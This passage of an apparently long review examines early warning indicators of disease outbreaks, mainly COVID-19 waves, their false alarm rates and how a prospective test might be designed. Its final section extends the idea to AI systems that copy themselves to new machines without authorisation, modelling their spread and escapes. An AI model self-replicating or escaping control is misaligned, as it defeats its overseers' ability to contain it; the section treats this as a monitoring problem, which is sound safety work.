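Proverbio and colleagues found that variance fell where R rose fast, and they too suspected that this was a remnant of the first wave. This independently supports the settling requirement. They avoided very wide windows partly because these might include earlier declines.

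For Luxembourg and Austria, however, the two studies appear to disagree. Proverbio and colleagues saw the variance rise shortly before the threshold in both countries. Dablander and colleagues found that one indicator rose and four fell in Luxembourg, while none rose and three fell in Austria. Proverbio and colleagues looked for a rise in the weeks around the threshold, but Dablander and colleagues measured a single trend over 75 days in Luxembourg and 77 in Austria. A variance that falls for two months and rises in the last week has a negative tau over the whole period, even if the final rise is real. Proverbio and colleagues also used different data, the number of people currently infected.

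### Why O'Brien and Clements found warnings

O'Brien and Clements studied the same wave, but almost every step of their method was different.

| | Dablander and colleagues | O'Brien and Clements |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the series | The day of the lowest R after the first wave | The end of the first wave, when cases had stopped falling |
| Event to predict | R passing 1 | A significant upward slope in daily cases |
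| Detrending | Average of the last four days | None |
| Window | The last 15 days | All days since the start of the series |
| Signal | A rising trend over the whole series | A composite score far above its own average on two consecutive days |
| Comparison with chance | 500 artificial series per country | None |

Restarting the series probably matters most. O'Brien and Clements began a new series for the United Kingdom on 7 July 2020, after the first wave had subsided, which removed most of the decline that pulls the indicators down. After that date, growth in cases could directly raise the standard deviation of the raw counts.

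The alarm rules can also give different results on the same data when an indicator jumps after a long decline. Suppose an indicator takes the values 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 14 and 20 on successive days. Kendall's tau is −0.17, so a test for a rising trend gives no warning. But the last two values both exceed the average so far by more than two standard deviations, so a rule like that of O'Brien and Clements gives one.

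O'Brien and Clements also dated the wave by rising cases, so some of their lead time may have come after R passed 1. Dablander and colleagues included part of that period in their series but did not date any alarms.

The two results are therefore compatible. O'Brien and Clements showed that a sensitive alarm often sounded before cases were clearly rising, but not that it sounded before the epidemic threshold was crossed, or how often it would sound when no wave followed. Dablander and colleagues showed that a conventional trend test would have failed across most of Europe, which leaves open whether the case counts contained useful information about the coming wave.

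Both groups agree that cases must settle before a new wave for the indicators to work well. O'Brien and Clements use this suggestion, from Dablander and colleagues, to explain why their own alarms came late for the third wave. Researchers at the University of Bristol likewise reported that their signals were most accurate when R had stayed low for a long time before an outbreak.

### The delay after R passes 1

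The slow decline after the first wave is an example of bifurcation delay, in which a system takes time to respond after crossing a threshold. The same delay occurs when an outbreak starts some time after R passes 1. Dibble and colleagues derived a formula for the distribution of these waiting times in a model with gradually changing transmission and random imports, and it generally agreed with their simulations. Dablander and colleagues suggest Hungary in 2020 as a possible real example, because cases there took a while to rise after R passed 1.

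Because of the delay, it is unclear how useful a warning that R is about to pass 1 would be. *Overlapping timescales obscure early warning signals of the second COVID-19 wave*, the published version of the study, notes that an outbreak may not follow until weeks or months later. R may also hover around 1 or fall again, as it did in several European countries, and governments can't impose strict measures every time it passes 1. Dablander and colleagues would prefer a method that estimates the probability of an outbreak. They also think that estimating R directly and forecasting when it will pass 1 may take similarly little effort and be more reliable than the indicators, though they did not test this.

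*Early-warning signals for infectious diseases with a social-media compartment*, a simulation study, finds that the indicators are sometimes useful for anticipating delayed outbreaks. It also proposes testing them on past epidemics by estimating R over time, separately identifying the dates when the behaviour of the case counts changed, and computing the indicators on the data leading up to each date. Applying this method to the second wave in Europe would show how many of the warnings found by O'Brien and Clements came before R passed 1 and how many came during the delay that followed.

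## COVID-19 in English districts: signals of peaks, and fluctuations that grow without a threshold

The studies of European and other countries tried to predict when a COVID-19 wave would begin. Looker, Rock and Dyson (2025), in *Identifying COVID-19 peaks using early warning signals*, also tried to predict when a wave would peak. They used English data from June 2020 to December 2021, which included peaks near the start of November 2020, January 2021 and July 2021.

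### What happens to R at a peak

A wave starts when R rises above 1. As people become immune or reduce their contacts, R falls, and infections peak when it drops below 1.

R can fall through 1 at a peak without crossing a threshold in the theory's sense. If each infected person would infect four others in a wholly susceptible population, R reaches 1 when three quarters of the population are immune, and infections stop growing. But the virus is as transmissible as before, and the disease can persist because births keep adding susceptible people. Looker and colleagues note that such a crossing doesn't change which long-term states of the system are stable. A wave also lacks the steady baseline that the formulas for slowing down assume.

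A lockdown is different because it reduces transmission itself. If each case would then infect fewer than one other person on average, even in a fully susceptible population, the disease has crossed the epidemic threshold towards elimination.

### Four simulated scenarios

Looker and colleagues first tested their method on an SEIR model of 100,000 people, with ten infected at the start. They ran 10,000 simulations of each of four scenarios, which differ in how the contact rate changes. The table shows the results for a virus resembling the Alpha variant, with an R of 4 in a wholly susceptible population.

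| Contact rate | What happens to R | When most signals came |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Falls through 1 as immunity grows | Days before the peak |
| Low at first, then rising | Rises through 1 around day 45, falls through 1 later | Between the two crossings |
| Falling gradually | Falls through 1 | More than five days before the peak |
| Dropping suddenly | Falls below 1 at once | After the drop |

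In the scenario with a rising contact rate, only 15% of the simulations gave a signal before R rose above 1. Looker and colleagues could not tell whether the later signals were delayed detections of that crossing or early warnings of the peak.

The parameters may explain the poor result. R stays at 0.5 for 30 days and then reaches 1 in about 14 days. As in the simulations of Dablander and colleagues, the decay time at R = 0.5 is about 26 days, so R changes faster than the number of infections can settle. The model also has no imported cases, and only a few people are still infected when R begins to rise.

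The good results for peaks come from favourable conditions. Looker and colleagues obtained the fluctuations by subtracting the average of all the simulations of a scenario, which is impossible for a real epidemic because it happens only once. Erratic reporting of 60% or 80% of cases barely changed the timing of the signals, but the reported share stayed constant throughout. R crosses 1 in every scenario, so the simulations can't show how often the method would give a signal when R doesn't cross 1.

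### From daily tests to a signal

The real data are daily counts of positive PCR tests in 315 lower-tier local authorities, here called districts. District populations range from about 40,000 in Rutland to 1.14 million in Birmingham. Looker and colleagues added the counts into rolling seven-day totals, divided them by population and subtracted the average for the surrounding National Health Service (NHS) region. They then calculated the variance over the previous seven days.

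The alarm rule was like that of O'Brien and Clements, but it used only the variance, which had to be more than two standard deviations from its running average for at least three consecutive days. The average restarted after each crossing of R = 1. Looker and colleagues dated the crossings afterwards by estimating R from the smoothed case counts.

Requiring three days instead of two is still a weak safeguard. If a laboratory reports a backlog of cases on a single day, those cases stay in the seven-day total for a week and can raise the variance for several days in a row.

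Subtracting the regional average removes a rise that all districts share equally, but not one that is proportional to each district's usual level. Suppose a district's case rate is always 20% above the regional average. When the average rises from 100 to 1,000 cases per 100,000 people, the difference rises from 20 to 200. Fluctuations in the difference become ten times as large and their variance a hundred times as large, although the district has not become less stable.

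### The Christmas peak and the seven regions

The variance gave a signal before the Christmas 2020 peak in 271 of the 315 districts (86%). Most of the other 44 had a flat peak or an R that stayed close to 1. The skewness, kurtosis and autocorrelation were too noisy to use, while the coefficient of variation and index of dispersion rarely produced a signal. The day-to-day change in variance was less reliable than the variance itself. Longer windows gave fewer and later signals.

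Looker and colleagues ignored signals before the end of October, because these probably marked the start of the wave rather than its peak. The first signals they counted came from seven districts on the same day, and the last came from North Warwickshire 74 days later. Since 74 days after the end of October is mid-January, the first signals must have come soon after the cut-off. They were therefore closer to the early November peak than to the Christmas peak they supposedly predicted.

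Signals generally came earliest in the East and South East and latest in the North West. Looker and colleagues suggest this pattern reflects the spread of the Alpha variant, which probably originated in or near Kent. If so, the variance may have shown where cases were already growing, which is useful but does not forecast a peak.

The study compared three statistics for the seven NHS regions. Spatial variance measures how much the districts of a region differ from each other on a given day. The other two are the variance over time of new hospital admissions and of the number of patients in hospital. The table shows how often each statistic gave a signal before the 21 main regional peaks, three in each region.

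| Statistic | Sensitivity | Peaks preceded by a signal |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial variance of cases | 1.000 | 21 of 21 |
| Variance of hospital admissions | 0.857 | 18 of 21 |
| Variance of patients in hospital | 0.810 | 17 of 21 |

The spatial variance did best, but only four peaks separate first from last, and the seven regions experienced the same three national waves. For the Christmas peak, its lead time ranged from four days in the Midlands to 23 days in the East of England. The hospital data did well considering that admissions lag behind infections, but Looker and colleagues warn that pressure to free beds and limits on capacity could distort the data.

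Rises in R were harder to predict than peaks. No region seems to have had a signal before R reached 1 in March 2021, although R had been below 1 since the January peak and so crossed 1 from below, as the theory describes. The district data also did not reliably identify the mid-2021 wave, though the spatial variance rose before it or only slightly after it began. Looker and colleagues write that the method might have given early warning of the Alpha and Delta waves, but they give no sensitivity for rises, and the evidence for Delta is weaker than the evidence for the peaks.

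### Why nearly every signal counts as correct

Looker and colleagues report no false alarm rate, and their scoring leaves little room for false alarms. They split the data at each crossing of R = 1, so a signal can come too early or too late, but every signal before the final stretch is followed by a crossing.

Every wave peaks eventually, so an alarm that responded only to growth would come before every peak without indicating when the growth would stop. A fairer test would check whether signals were more common in the two weeks before a peak than earlier in the same wave. It would also compare the variance with a simple rule, such as an alarm whenever cases have doubled.

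The timing of the restrictions supports the explanation that the signals came from growth. England's third national lockdown began in early January 2021, around the time of the peak. If the lockdown helped to end the wave, fluctuations in November and December could not have predicted its effect, just as fluctuations in the simulations did not predict the sudden drop. Many districts still had signals beforehand.

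### How a disturbance can grow in a stable system

Variance can rise during a wave for another reason, which involves neither an approaching threshold nor a mere increase in the number of cases. Troude, Lera and colleagues (2024), in *Illusions of Criticality*, illustrate it with two variables, x and y, that affect each other unequally. With a decay rate of 2, their equations are:

dx/dt = −2x + y/k

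dy/dt = kx − 2y

Small random disturbances also act on both variables. x affects y with strength k, and y affects x with strength 1/k, so the strength of the feedback loop, k × 1/k, is always 1. Any disturbance therefore eventually fades at the rate 1, whatever the value of k.

A single disturbance can grow before it fades, as in the earlier measles example. If k is 10 and a disturbance raises x to 1 while y is 0, y rises to 1.9 after about half a unit of time and has fallen to 0.09 after four units.

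Troude and colleagues also analyze the effect of continual random disturbances. The table uses their formulas, with the same disturbance strength in every row.

| k | Highest y after a disturbance of 1 in x | Variance of y | Autocorrelation of y, readings half a unit apart | Decay time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.51 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 8.9 | 0.78 | 1 |

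When k rises from 1 to 10, the variance grows 13-fold and the autocorrelation rises too, but the system is no closer to losing its stability. An analyst who sees only y would find both classic signs of critical slowing down. Measuring the decay time of the slowest part of the disturbance would reveal the error, but this time is hard to estimate from real data.

Troude and colleagues also simulated systems approaching a real threshold, including one whose threshold is of the same mathematical type as the epidemic threshold. In a rolling window, the variance and the estimated speed of recovery followed very similar trends in these systems and in one where only k changed. The researchers argue that a system passes through a phase of such temporary growth before it reaches a real threshold, so the indicators can make it look closer to the threshold than it is.

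### Two peaks in the variance of one epidemic

Susceptible and infected people also affect each other unequally. Extra susceptible people lead to more infections, extra infections use up susceptible people, and the strength of both effects changes during a wave. Looker and colleagues used an SIR model with births and deaths to work out the consequences in their 2026 paper on critical-like growth.

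In the main example, each case would infect four others in a wholly susceptible population, and the infectious period is 14 days. At the start, 40% of people are susceptible and 5% are infected, so R is 1.6. The variance of the number infected has two peaks. The larger one comes early in the wave, when small differences between epidemics grow on their own, so an epidemic with slightly more cases than average pulls further ahead. The variance reaches this peak just before such differences begin to shrink.

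The smaller peak comes later, when differences should be shrinking. The interaction between susceptible and infected people keeps changing, which temporarily adds to the variance of the number infected. The transmission rate is constant throughout, so neither peak indicates an approach to the epidemic threshold.

They also simulated a disease that was dying out, with 0.84 infections per case in a wholly susceptible population and 10% of people infected at the start. The variance rose at first in this case too, entirely because of chance infections and recoveries. The rise was partly a result of the set-up, since all the simulations began in the same state and the variance could only rise from zero.

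To check the calculations, Looker and colleagues ran 10,000 random simulations of each case in populations of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. The results matched the theory at every population size for the declining disease, but only in the larger populations for the growing epidemic. With 1,000 people, some outbreaks took off late, which increased the variance and smoothed away the smaller peak. The formulas also fail very close to a real threshold, where they predict that the variance becomes infinite.

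The variance in these calculations measures differences between thousands of simulated epidemics on the same day. Looker and colleagues acknowledge that fluctuations over time in one real epidemic are not a safe substitute, because conditions change during a wave. Records from several similar epidemics might work better. The spatial variance in the English study comes closest to this because it compares districts on the same day, which may partly explain why it did best. However, the districts differ from one another, and people carry infections between them.

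### A warning of waves, or a false warning of a threshold

Troude and colleagues treat temporary growth as a source of false alarms, whereas Looker and colleagues hope to use it to anticipate peaks and troughs. Both can be right because a rising variance, like the alarms of O'Brien and Clements, can be a useful sign of a wave without showing that R is about to pass 1.

Looker and colleagues also think the effect helps explain why signals worked better for some COVID-19 waves than for others. Changes in variance around a peak could hide the approach to the next threshold, adding to the problem of unsettled case counts that Dablander and colleagues described.

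R alone doesn't show whether such temporary growth is possible, so *The epidemicity index of recurrent SARS-CoV-2 infections* (Mari, Casagrandi and colleagues, 2021) proposed a separate index for it. *Epidemicity conditions in spatial models of infectious diseases* defines a version for daily or weekly data as the largest factor by which any disturbance could multiply the number of infected people in one time step. A temporary outbreak is possible if this index is above 1 while R is below 1.

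Calculating the index requires a transmission model. Looker and colleagues suggest instead estimating from the data how unequally the variables affect each other, and using that estimate alongside the usual indicators to distinguish real slowing down from temporary growth. They cite recent methods for this but did not try them on surveillance data. Troude and colleagues used recordings of brain activity during an epileptic seizure as their real-world example.

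## How often the signals appeared and how often they misled

In most of the retrospective tests, a signal preceded most of the outbreaks. The tests provide much less information about signals that were not followed by an outbreak. The table compares twelve of the tests. "Score" stands for the alarm that Brett and Rohani trained on simulated epidemics.

| Test and data | Indicators | Outbreaks flagged | False alarms | Lead time | Null model | Better than the plain mean? |
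|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria in Kericho, monthly hospital cases | Ten | 1 of 1, by five indicators | Not counted | 15 months (autocovariance), 4 months (variance) | 10,000 shuffled series | Unclear |
| Mumps in England, weekly confirmed cases | Score | National outbreak, and 23 of 157 areas on its eve | 4.6 areas in an average week before 2000 | About 4 years | Simulated epidemics | Yes, for most of the time after 2000 |
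| Pertussis in 49 US places, monthly cases | Score | Nearly all of 37 | 4 to 6 of 12 quiet places | Not measurable | Simulated epidemics | Yes, but no better than the trend in cases |
| Dengue in Puerto Rico, weekly confirmed cases | Score | 4 of 4 large outbreaks | 4 of 8 alarms | 4 to 18 months | Simulated epidemics | Not tested |
| Plague in Madagascar, daily bubonic cases | Score | 1 of 1 | Not counted | About 30 days | Simulated epidemics | Not tested |
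| Measles in Niger, simulations from fitted models | Several | AUC often near 1 after deep outbreaks | Part of the AUC | Not given | Earlier half of each simulation | No |
| Measles in California, tweets | Three | 11 of 18 trends rose | Not counted | Not given | Simulated opinion | Not tested |
| COVID-19, first wave in nine countries, cumulative cases | Variance and autocorrelation | 7 of 9 | Not counted | Not given | 1,000 shuffled series per country | Not tested |
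| COVID-19, up to three waves in 24 countries, daily cases | Composite of three | About 72% of waves, some of them late | Not counted | From 14.6 days before the first wave to 5.0 days after the start of the third | None | Not tested |
| COVID-19, return in ten places, people infected | Four | Variance AUC of 0.67 to 0.71 where R rose slowly | Part of the AUC | 5 days at best | Earlier days in the same places | Not tested |
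| COVID-19, second wave in 27 European countries, daily cases | Ten | At least one rise in 16 of 27 | Not counted | Not given | 500 series per country from a fitted model | No, in simulations |
| COVID-19 peaks in 315 English districts, daily positive tests | Variance | 271 of 315 | Not counted | 4 to 23 days in a regional version | None | Not tested |

Seven of the twelve tests have no count of false alarms. In two more, the AUC takes false alarms into account but doesn't show how many a health agency would face at a given alarm level. Only the pertussis test yields the share of quiet places that had an alarm. Without that share, the lead times are hard to judge, because an alarm that is always on would precede every outbreak and have the longest lead time.

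Few researchers compared their indicators with a plain average of cases. Only Brett and Rohani's score clearly beat the average, for mumps and for pertussis, and in the pertussis test it did no better than the trend in cases. Arnold and Ferrari made the comparison in measles simulations. For each indicator, they tried many alarm rules, varying how extreme a value had to be and how many times in a row it had to occur. They kept the rule with the highest accuracy, the average of the sensitivity and the share of quiet series without an alarm, for which guessing gives 0.5. With a perfect diagnostic test, the mean and the variance both reached 0.72, the autocovariance 0.70 and the lag-1 autocorrelation 0.62. These figures are probably too high, because they chose the rules on the same 200 series that they used for the scores.

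### The systematic review: 36 of 37 studies with a signal

The published record looks far more favourable. For the systematic review *The potential of resilience indicators to anticipate infectious disease outbreaks*, Delecroix and colleagues collected 37 studies from 2013 to 2022. In 36 of them, researchers detected significant signs of slowing down before an outbreak or an elimination. (The abstract counts 16 studies with real data and the text counts 17.)

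The review set a low bar for counting a study among its 36 successes. The one exception appears to be a study of the first COVID-19 wave that used Fisher information. If so, the study of the second wave by Dablander and colleagues counts as a success, although falling indicators outnumbered rising ones by almost three to one. The review also counts a study of lymphatic filariasis, a parasitic worm disease, as a success, although the autocorrelation decreased before mass drug treatment eliminated the infection. Critical slowing down should raise the autocorrelation, so this result contradicts the theory.

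The abstract gives a sensitivity range of 0.03 to 1, but this range mixes two measures and can't be read as the share of outbreaks detected. Most of the underlying studies measured an AUC, and the same figures appear in the text as "performance". For COVID-19 the lowest value is 0.04, which matches the AUC that Proverbio and colleagues found for the coefficient of variation where R rose fast. An AUC of 0.04 means that the indicator nearly always fell before the disease returned, whereas a sensitivity of 0.04 would mean that 96% of outbreaks came without a signal.

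The abstract gives lead times of 10 days to 68 months, but the text also mentions lead times of zero and three days. Only ten studies gave a lead time, and only one gave a false alarm rate. Delecroix and colleagues warn that publication bias probably makes the indicators look better than they are, since researchers and journals tend to publish positive results. Their search may have added to this bias because it started from studies that cite one of two influential papers on critical slowing down, and people who cite those papers are likely to find the idea promising. They also didn't register a protocol for the review.

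Dynamical network markers, a different family of methods, had the best scores in the review. They use case counts from many locations. The analyst links the locations according to transport and population, then measures how strongly their case counts move together. Five studies applied these methods to influenza or COVID-19, with sensitivities from 0.74 to 1 and lead times from three days to two months. For influenza in Japan, the performance was 0.898 and the lead time was three to nine weeks.

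Influenza returns to Japan every winter, however, so an alarm issued automatically each autumn would also precede every outbreak. Delecroix and colleagues themselves consider seasonal changes in R too fast to detect slowing down, so these successes probably have another cause, such as early cases spreading from one city to the next.

### Records chosen because an outbreak followed

Most of the tests in the table begin with a record that ends in a known outbreak. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, compare this practice with a mistake in a California criminal case. An expert witness calculated that a random person had a less than 1 in 12 million chance of matching the culprit's description, and the lower courts convicted a man who matched it. California's supreme court reversed the conviction in 1968. In a city of millions, more than one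 person may match even a rare description, so a small chance of a match doesn't imply a small chance of innocence.

The same mistake in a test of warning signals is to treat the share of outbreaks that had a signal as the share of signals that lead to an outbreak. Boettiger and Hastings also showed that choosing records by how they ended can create signals even when no tipping point was approaching. They simulated a population that normally stays near a stable size but dies out if it falls below a critical one. They held conditions constant, so there was no trend to detect, but 266 of 1,000 runs collapsed by chance.

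They then measured the trends in variance and autocorrelation just before each of the 266 collapses, using Kendall's tau. Many of these runs had a much higher tau than runs in which the population survived, although the same process had produced both. Because the population tends to return to its normal size, it reaches the critical size only after many unlucky steps in quick succession. During such an excursion, neighbouring values are all far from the average and on the same side of it, which raises both indicators. Ending the record before the excursion would avoid the problem, but nobody can tell where it began without a model.

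Case counts can behave in the same way. In the simple model of imports, transmission and recovery, about 4% of the chains that imports start will reach 50 cases if R stays at 0.9. With one import a week, that makes about two such chains a year without any change in R. A search of old records for outbreaks would pick out these episodes, and counts would vary more than usual before each peak. These outbreaks end by themselves, unlike the collapses in the simulation, but *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) extends the argument to any unusually large deviation, whether or not the system ends in a new state.

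This bias matters most for small outbreaks in sparse records, such as the minor dengue outbreaks in Puerto Rico. It is unlikely to explain the large COVID-19 waves, in which R clearly passed 1.

Boettiger and Hastings recommend experiments with many replicates, where the researcher sees every run and not just the collapses. Epidemiologists can't rerun an epidemic, but they can include places where no outbreak followed. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026), a study of honey bees, shows how to organise such a test in four steps. The researchers ask whether a sudden collapse is plausible for a colony, whether it would produce slowing down in a model, whether realistic measurements would reveal the signal, and whether the signal separates colonies that collapse from colonies that survive. Most of the disease tests stop before the last step.

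### When outbreaks are rare

A signal that never misses an outbreak can still give mostly false alarms if few places are heading for one. In the pertussis test, nearly all the places with a resurgence had an alarm, but so did 30% to 50% of those without one. The table applies a sensitivity of 100% and a false alarm rate of 40% to 1,000 places and varies the share heading for an outbreak.

| Share heading for an outbreak | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
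|---|---|---|---|
| 76% (37 of 49, as in the pertussis test) | 755 | 98 | 89% |
| 20% | 200 | 320 | 38% |
| 5% | 50 | 380 | 12% |
| 1% | 10 | 396 | 2% |

In every row, the alarm detects 100% of outbreaks and has a 40% false alarm rate, so it raises the odds of an outbreak by a factor of 2.5. That makes a likely outbreak very likely but leaves a rare one improbable. If 5% of places are heading for an outbreak, the false alarm rate has to be about 5% for half of the alarms to be correct, and about 0.6% for nine in ten to be correct.

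The 12% share of correct alarms is uncertain because it rests on 12 quiet states. If five of the 12 had an alarm, the 95% confidence interval for the false alarm rate runs from about 15% to 72%, and the share of correct alarms would lie between 7% and 26%. Brett and Rohani's circular method of sorting the states adds further doubt. If the accuracy of 0.72 in Arnold and Ferrari's simulations comes from a sensitivity of 72% and a false alarm rate of 28%, the share of correct alarms is also 12% when 5% of places are at risk.

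An alarm of this kind can still help rule places out. If its sensitivity is close to 100%, a place without an alarm has almost no risk. In the 5% row, 570 of the 1,000 places have no alarm, so an agency could concentrate its vaccination surveys on the other 430. This would be unsafe with the COVID-19 composite, which missed about 28% of waves.

Whether a 12% success rate is acceptable depends on the response. Checking vaccination records in eight districts to find the one at risk may be worthwhile, but closing schools in all eight is not. Delecroix and colleagues also warn that a mistaken sign of elimination could lead a government to end a control programme too early.

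### Different indicators in different tests

No indicator did well in every comparison. The table shows how many studies in the review ranked each indicator among the best, how it performed in the Niger models, how accurate it was in Arnold and Ferrari's simulations, and what share of COVID-19 waves it missed in O'Brien and Clements's study.

| Indicator | Among the best in the review | Niger models | Accuracy, simulated measles | COVID-19 waves missed |
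|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 19 of 37 | Good | 0.72 | 37% |
| Mean | 8 of 37 | Good | 0.72 | Not tested |
| Lag-1 autocorrelation | 12 of 37 | Good | 0.62 | 53% |
| Coefficient of variation | 8 of 37 | Poor | 0.50 | Not tested |
| Skewness | Not given | Poor | 0.60 | 43% |
| Kurtosis | Not given | Poor | 0.58 | Not tested |

Skewness, kurtosis and the coefficient of variation rank lowest in most of these comparisons, yet they have the largest weights in the mumps alarm. An indicator that performs poorly alone may therefore still be useful in a combined score, but the combined score's success is not evidence for using any of the three alone.

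The case for autocorrelation is strongest in theory. Delecroix and colleagues recommend it as the first choice because variance can fall before an elimination, and some kinds of random disturbance can hide a rise in variance. But in the COVID-19 tests, where records were short and growth alone could raise the variance, autocorrelation was usually weaker than variance. *An early warning indicator trained on stochastic disease-spreading models with different noises* reports an AUC for autocorrelation above 0.85 in three of four simulated disease models, but below 0.5 on real COVID-19 cases from Edmonton, Canada.

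Because no indicator consistently performs best, researchers have a lot of freedom in choosing one. Someone who computes ten indicators can nearly always find one that rose before a given outbreak, and can usually find a theoretical reason for it afterwards. Such a search can help researchers choose an indicator, but they can test that choice only on new outbreaks.

### Trained classifiers on real outbreaks

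Two 2024 studies trained a computer to recognize the warning pattern in simulated epidemics, then tested it on real data. Unlike most earlier tests, both included series without outbreaks as well as series with them.

In the Edmonton study, Chakraborty, Gao and colleagues trained neural networks on 100,000 simulations with three kinds of random disturbance, using series of 500 points for one version and 100 points for another. They compared both with the network that Bury and colleagues had trained on general equations. On simulated epidemics, the 500-point version had an AUC of about 1.

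They estimated R from Edmonton's daily cases between March 2020 and July 2023 and found seven periods in which R stayed below 1 for at least eight weeks before crossing it. Variance, autocorrelation, the general network and the 500-point network all had AUCs below 0.5, worse than guessing. The 100-point network reached 0.71. It correctly predicted a crossing in all 35 forecasts from the seven full periods, but also predicted one in about half of the 35 forecasts from the quiet series.

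Chakraborty and colleagues made the quiet series by removing the last four weeks from the same seven periods, so every quiet series also led up to a crossing. A forecast that gave more than four weeks' warning would have counted as a false alarm. The test therefore measures whether a method can tell a crossing happening now from one a month away, and it can't show how the network would behave in a city where R stays low.

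In *Early detection of disease outbreaks and non-outbreaks using incidence data*, Gao, Chakraborty and colleagues trained 32 classifiers, all of which had an AUC above 0.99 on new simulations. For the outbreak test, they used 19 periods before COVID-19 waves in Singapore. For the non-outbreak test, they used Hong Kong's SARS records from late April 2003 onwards, when R stayed below 1 and the disease did not return.

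Most classifiers that recognised the Singapore outbreaks failed on the Hong Kong series. The most extreme were those that label a new series by how closely it resembles the simulated ones. They identified nearly every Singapore outbreak but mislabelled most of the Hong Kong series as outbreaks. Seven of the 32 classifiers got every Hong Kong series right, and two of those, both simple logistic regressions on five warning indicators, also got every Singapore series right.

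The two perfect scores are limited evidence. Gao and colleagues identified the two classifiers after seeing the results of all 32. The 1,200 Hong Kong series are random pieces of a single record of about eleven weeks, so they represent only one non-outbreak. For Singapore, only weekly totals were available, so the researchers spread each total evenly over seven days. This removes the daily fluctuations that the indicators are supposed to measure and makes neighbouring days almost identical. Each place supplied only one kind of series, so the researchers couldn't calculate an AUC, and a classifier that always predicted "outbreak" would have scored 100% on Singapore.

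They also tested the classifiers on 194 series from 18 countries and found much lower accuracy than in Singapore. They had expected this because their model assumes that everyone in the population mixes evenly, which is more realistic for a city than for a large country. But a health agency would want to use the method in large countries too.

### Conditions for a useful signal

Four conditions separate most of the successes from most of the failures: R changes slowly, cases have settled after the last wave, the record is long enough, and reporting is steady.

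Variance did well as a warning signal where COVID-19 returned slowly, but variance fell where the disease returned fast. In simulations by Miller and colleagues, cited in the review, strong seasonal swings on top of a gradual rise in R lowered the indicators' performance by only 0.02 to 0.07, from 0.85. But if the season itself pushes R above 1, as it may have done every year in Kericho, R approaches 1 within weeks and the indicators have little time to respond.

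The indicators need a settled baseline, which the second COVID-19 wave in Europe lacked. This requirement also affects diseases with regular epidemics. Tredennick and colleagues note that the indicators might rise and fall with the seasons, so an agency would have to restart the calculation each season. It would then lose the long record that the indicators need.

Harris and colleagues ask for regular reports covering tens to hundreds of generations of infection. The median series for the second wave in Europe lasted about six weeks, or roughly ten generations at four days each, and the 15-day window covered fewer than four generations. Researchers agree less on how often to report. Delecroix and colleagues recommend a reporting interval shorter than the infectious period, but Brett, O'Dea and colleagues, whom they cite, found that correlation-based indicators work best with longer intervals.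 The best interval probably depends on the indicator, so an agency that tracks several indicators may need more than one interval.

Inaccurate tests add patients with other diseases to the case counts, and how much this matters varies by country. Arnold and Ferrari cite estimates that rubella, which resembles measles, is about nine times as common as measles in Guinea-Bissau and about equally common in Botswana. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, measles is about 20 times as common as rubella. An imperfect measles test could therefore work well there but make the indicators unreliable in Guinea-Bissau, where rubella epidemics would produce peaks of their own. In Arnold and Ferrari's simulations, the mean was the indicator least sensitive to such epidemics, provided that the test was right more than 95% of the time.

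These conditions are reasonable, but researchers mostly identified them after a test had failed. Any failure is then easy to excuse, because surveillance data nearly always violate at least one condition. The conditions also don't explain some of the successes. In the first COVID-19 wave, R was above 1 from the start, but the indicators still rose in most countries. The plague alarm sounded after 27 days of data. If slowing down was impossible in these cases, something else produced the signals, and it may also have produced them where the conditions held.

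### A test that could settle the question

All twelve tests in the table used outbreaks that had already happened. Tredennick and colleagues call for forecasts recorded in advance. A convincing test of this kind would be preregistered, meaning that before the data exist, the researchers would publish their whole method, including the places, the source of the case counts, the indicators, the window, the detrending and the alarm level. They would also define what counts as an outbreak and how early an alarm can come and still count as correct.

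The list of places to test should include everywhere with adequate records, whether or not anyone expects an outbreak there. To decide which records are adequate, researchers could use the approach in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*. They would simulate series as short and sparse as the real ones, with and without an approaching threshold, and plot how many outbreaks an indicator detects at each false alarm rate. If the indicator can't distinguish the two kinds of simulated series, including that place would only add noise. Researchers would have to exclude such places before the test begins.

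The study would also have to be large. If 5% of places have an outbreak in a given year, following 200 places for three years would give about 30 outbreaks and 570 quiet years. If the alarm detected 80% of the outbreaks, the 95% margin of error on that rate would be about 14 percentage points. If it also sounded in 10% of the quiet years, the margin on that rate would be about 2.5 points, and roughly 30% of all alarms would be correct. Neighbouring places often share an outbreak, so the real uncertainty would be greater.

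At the end, the researchers would compare the indicators with the mean, the trend in cases and a simple growth-rate alarm, all set to the same false alarm rate. A separate team could estimate R for each place without knowing when the alarms sounded. This would distinguish warnings that came before R passed 1 from those that only detected an epidemic in progress, which most of the COVID-19 tests couldn't do.

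Brett and Rohani published their data and code in 2020, so anyone could now run the alarm unchanged on case counts reported since then. The outbreaks would already be known, but nobody could have adjusted the algorithm to fit them. Researchers would still need to choose the diseases and places in advance so that they couldn't select records that suit the method.

In a live test, unlike a retrospective one, an alarm counts as false if health officers act on it and prevent the outbreak. Researchers could withhold all the alarms until the study ends, but this is hard to justify if they believe the alarms work. They could instead pass on a random half. The withheld half would show how often the alarms are right, and comparing the two halves would show whether acting on them prevents outbreaks.

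## What the record implies for incidents of self-copying AI

An AI replicator is an AI system that copies itself to new machines without authorisation and keeps running there. If replicators escaped occasionally and every chain of copies died out, incident counts would resemble the case counts of a disease below the epidemic threshold. Rising variance and autocorrelation in the incident counts might then be a sign that the copies were close to sustaining their own spread.

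Nobody seems to have proposed using these indicators for AI incidents. The closest published work is on threshold models, which describe when a population of AI systems would start to grow but provide no warning that the threshold is near. Applying the indicators to AI therefore rests on an analogy with disease that no one has tested.

### Copies, shutdowns and escapes

For a replicator, R is the average number of surviving copies that each copy makes before it stops running. An import is a fresh escape or a deliberate release, and it starts a new chain of copies.

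Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, describe the growth of an AI population. Each system repeatedly tries to add others. An attempt succeeds with probability q, a success adds κ systems on average, and a fraction μ of all systems disappears in the time that one attempt takes. A system therefore makes 1/μ attempts on average, so R = κq/μ. This is the simple disease model with copying in place of infection and shutdown in place of recovery.

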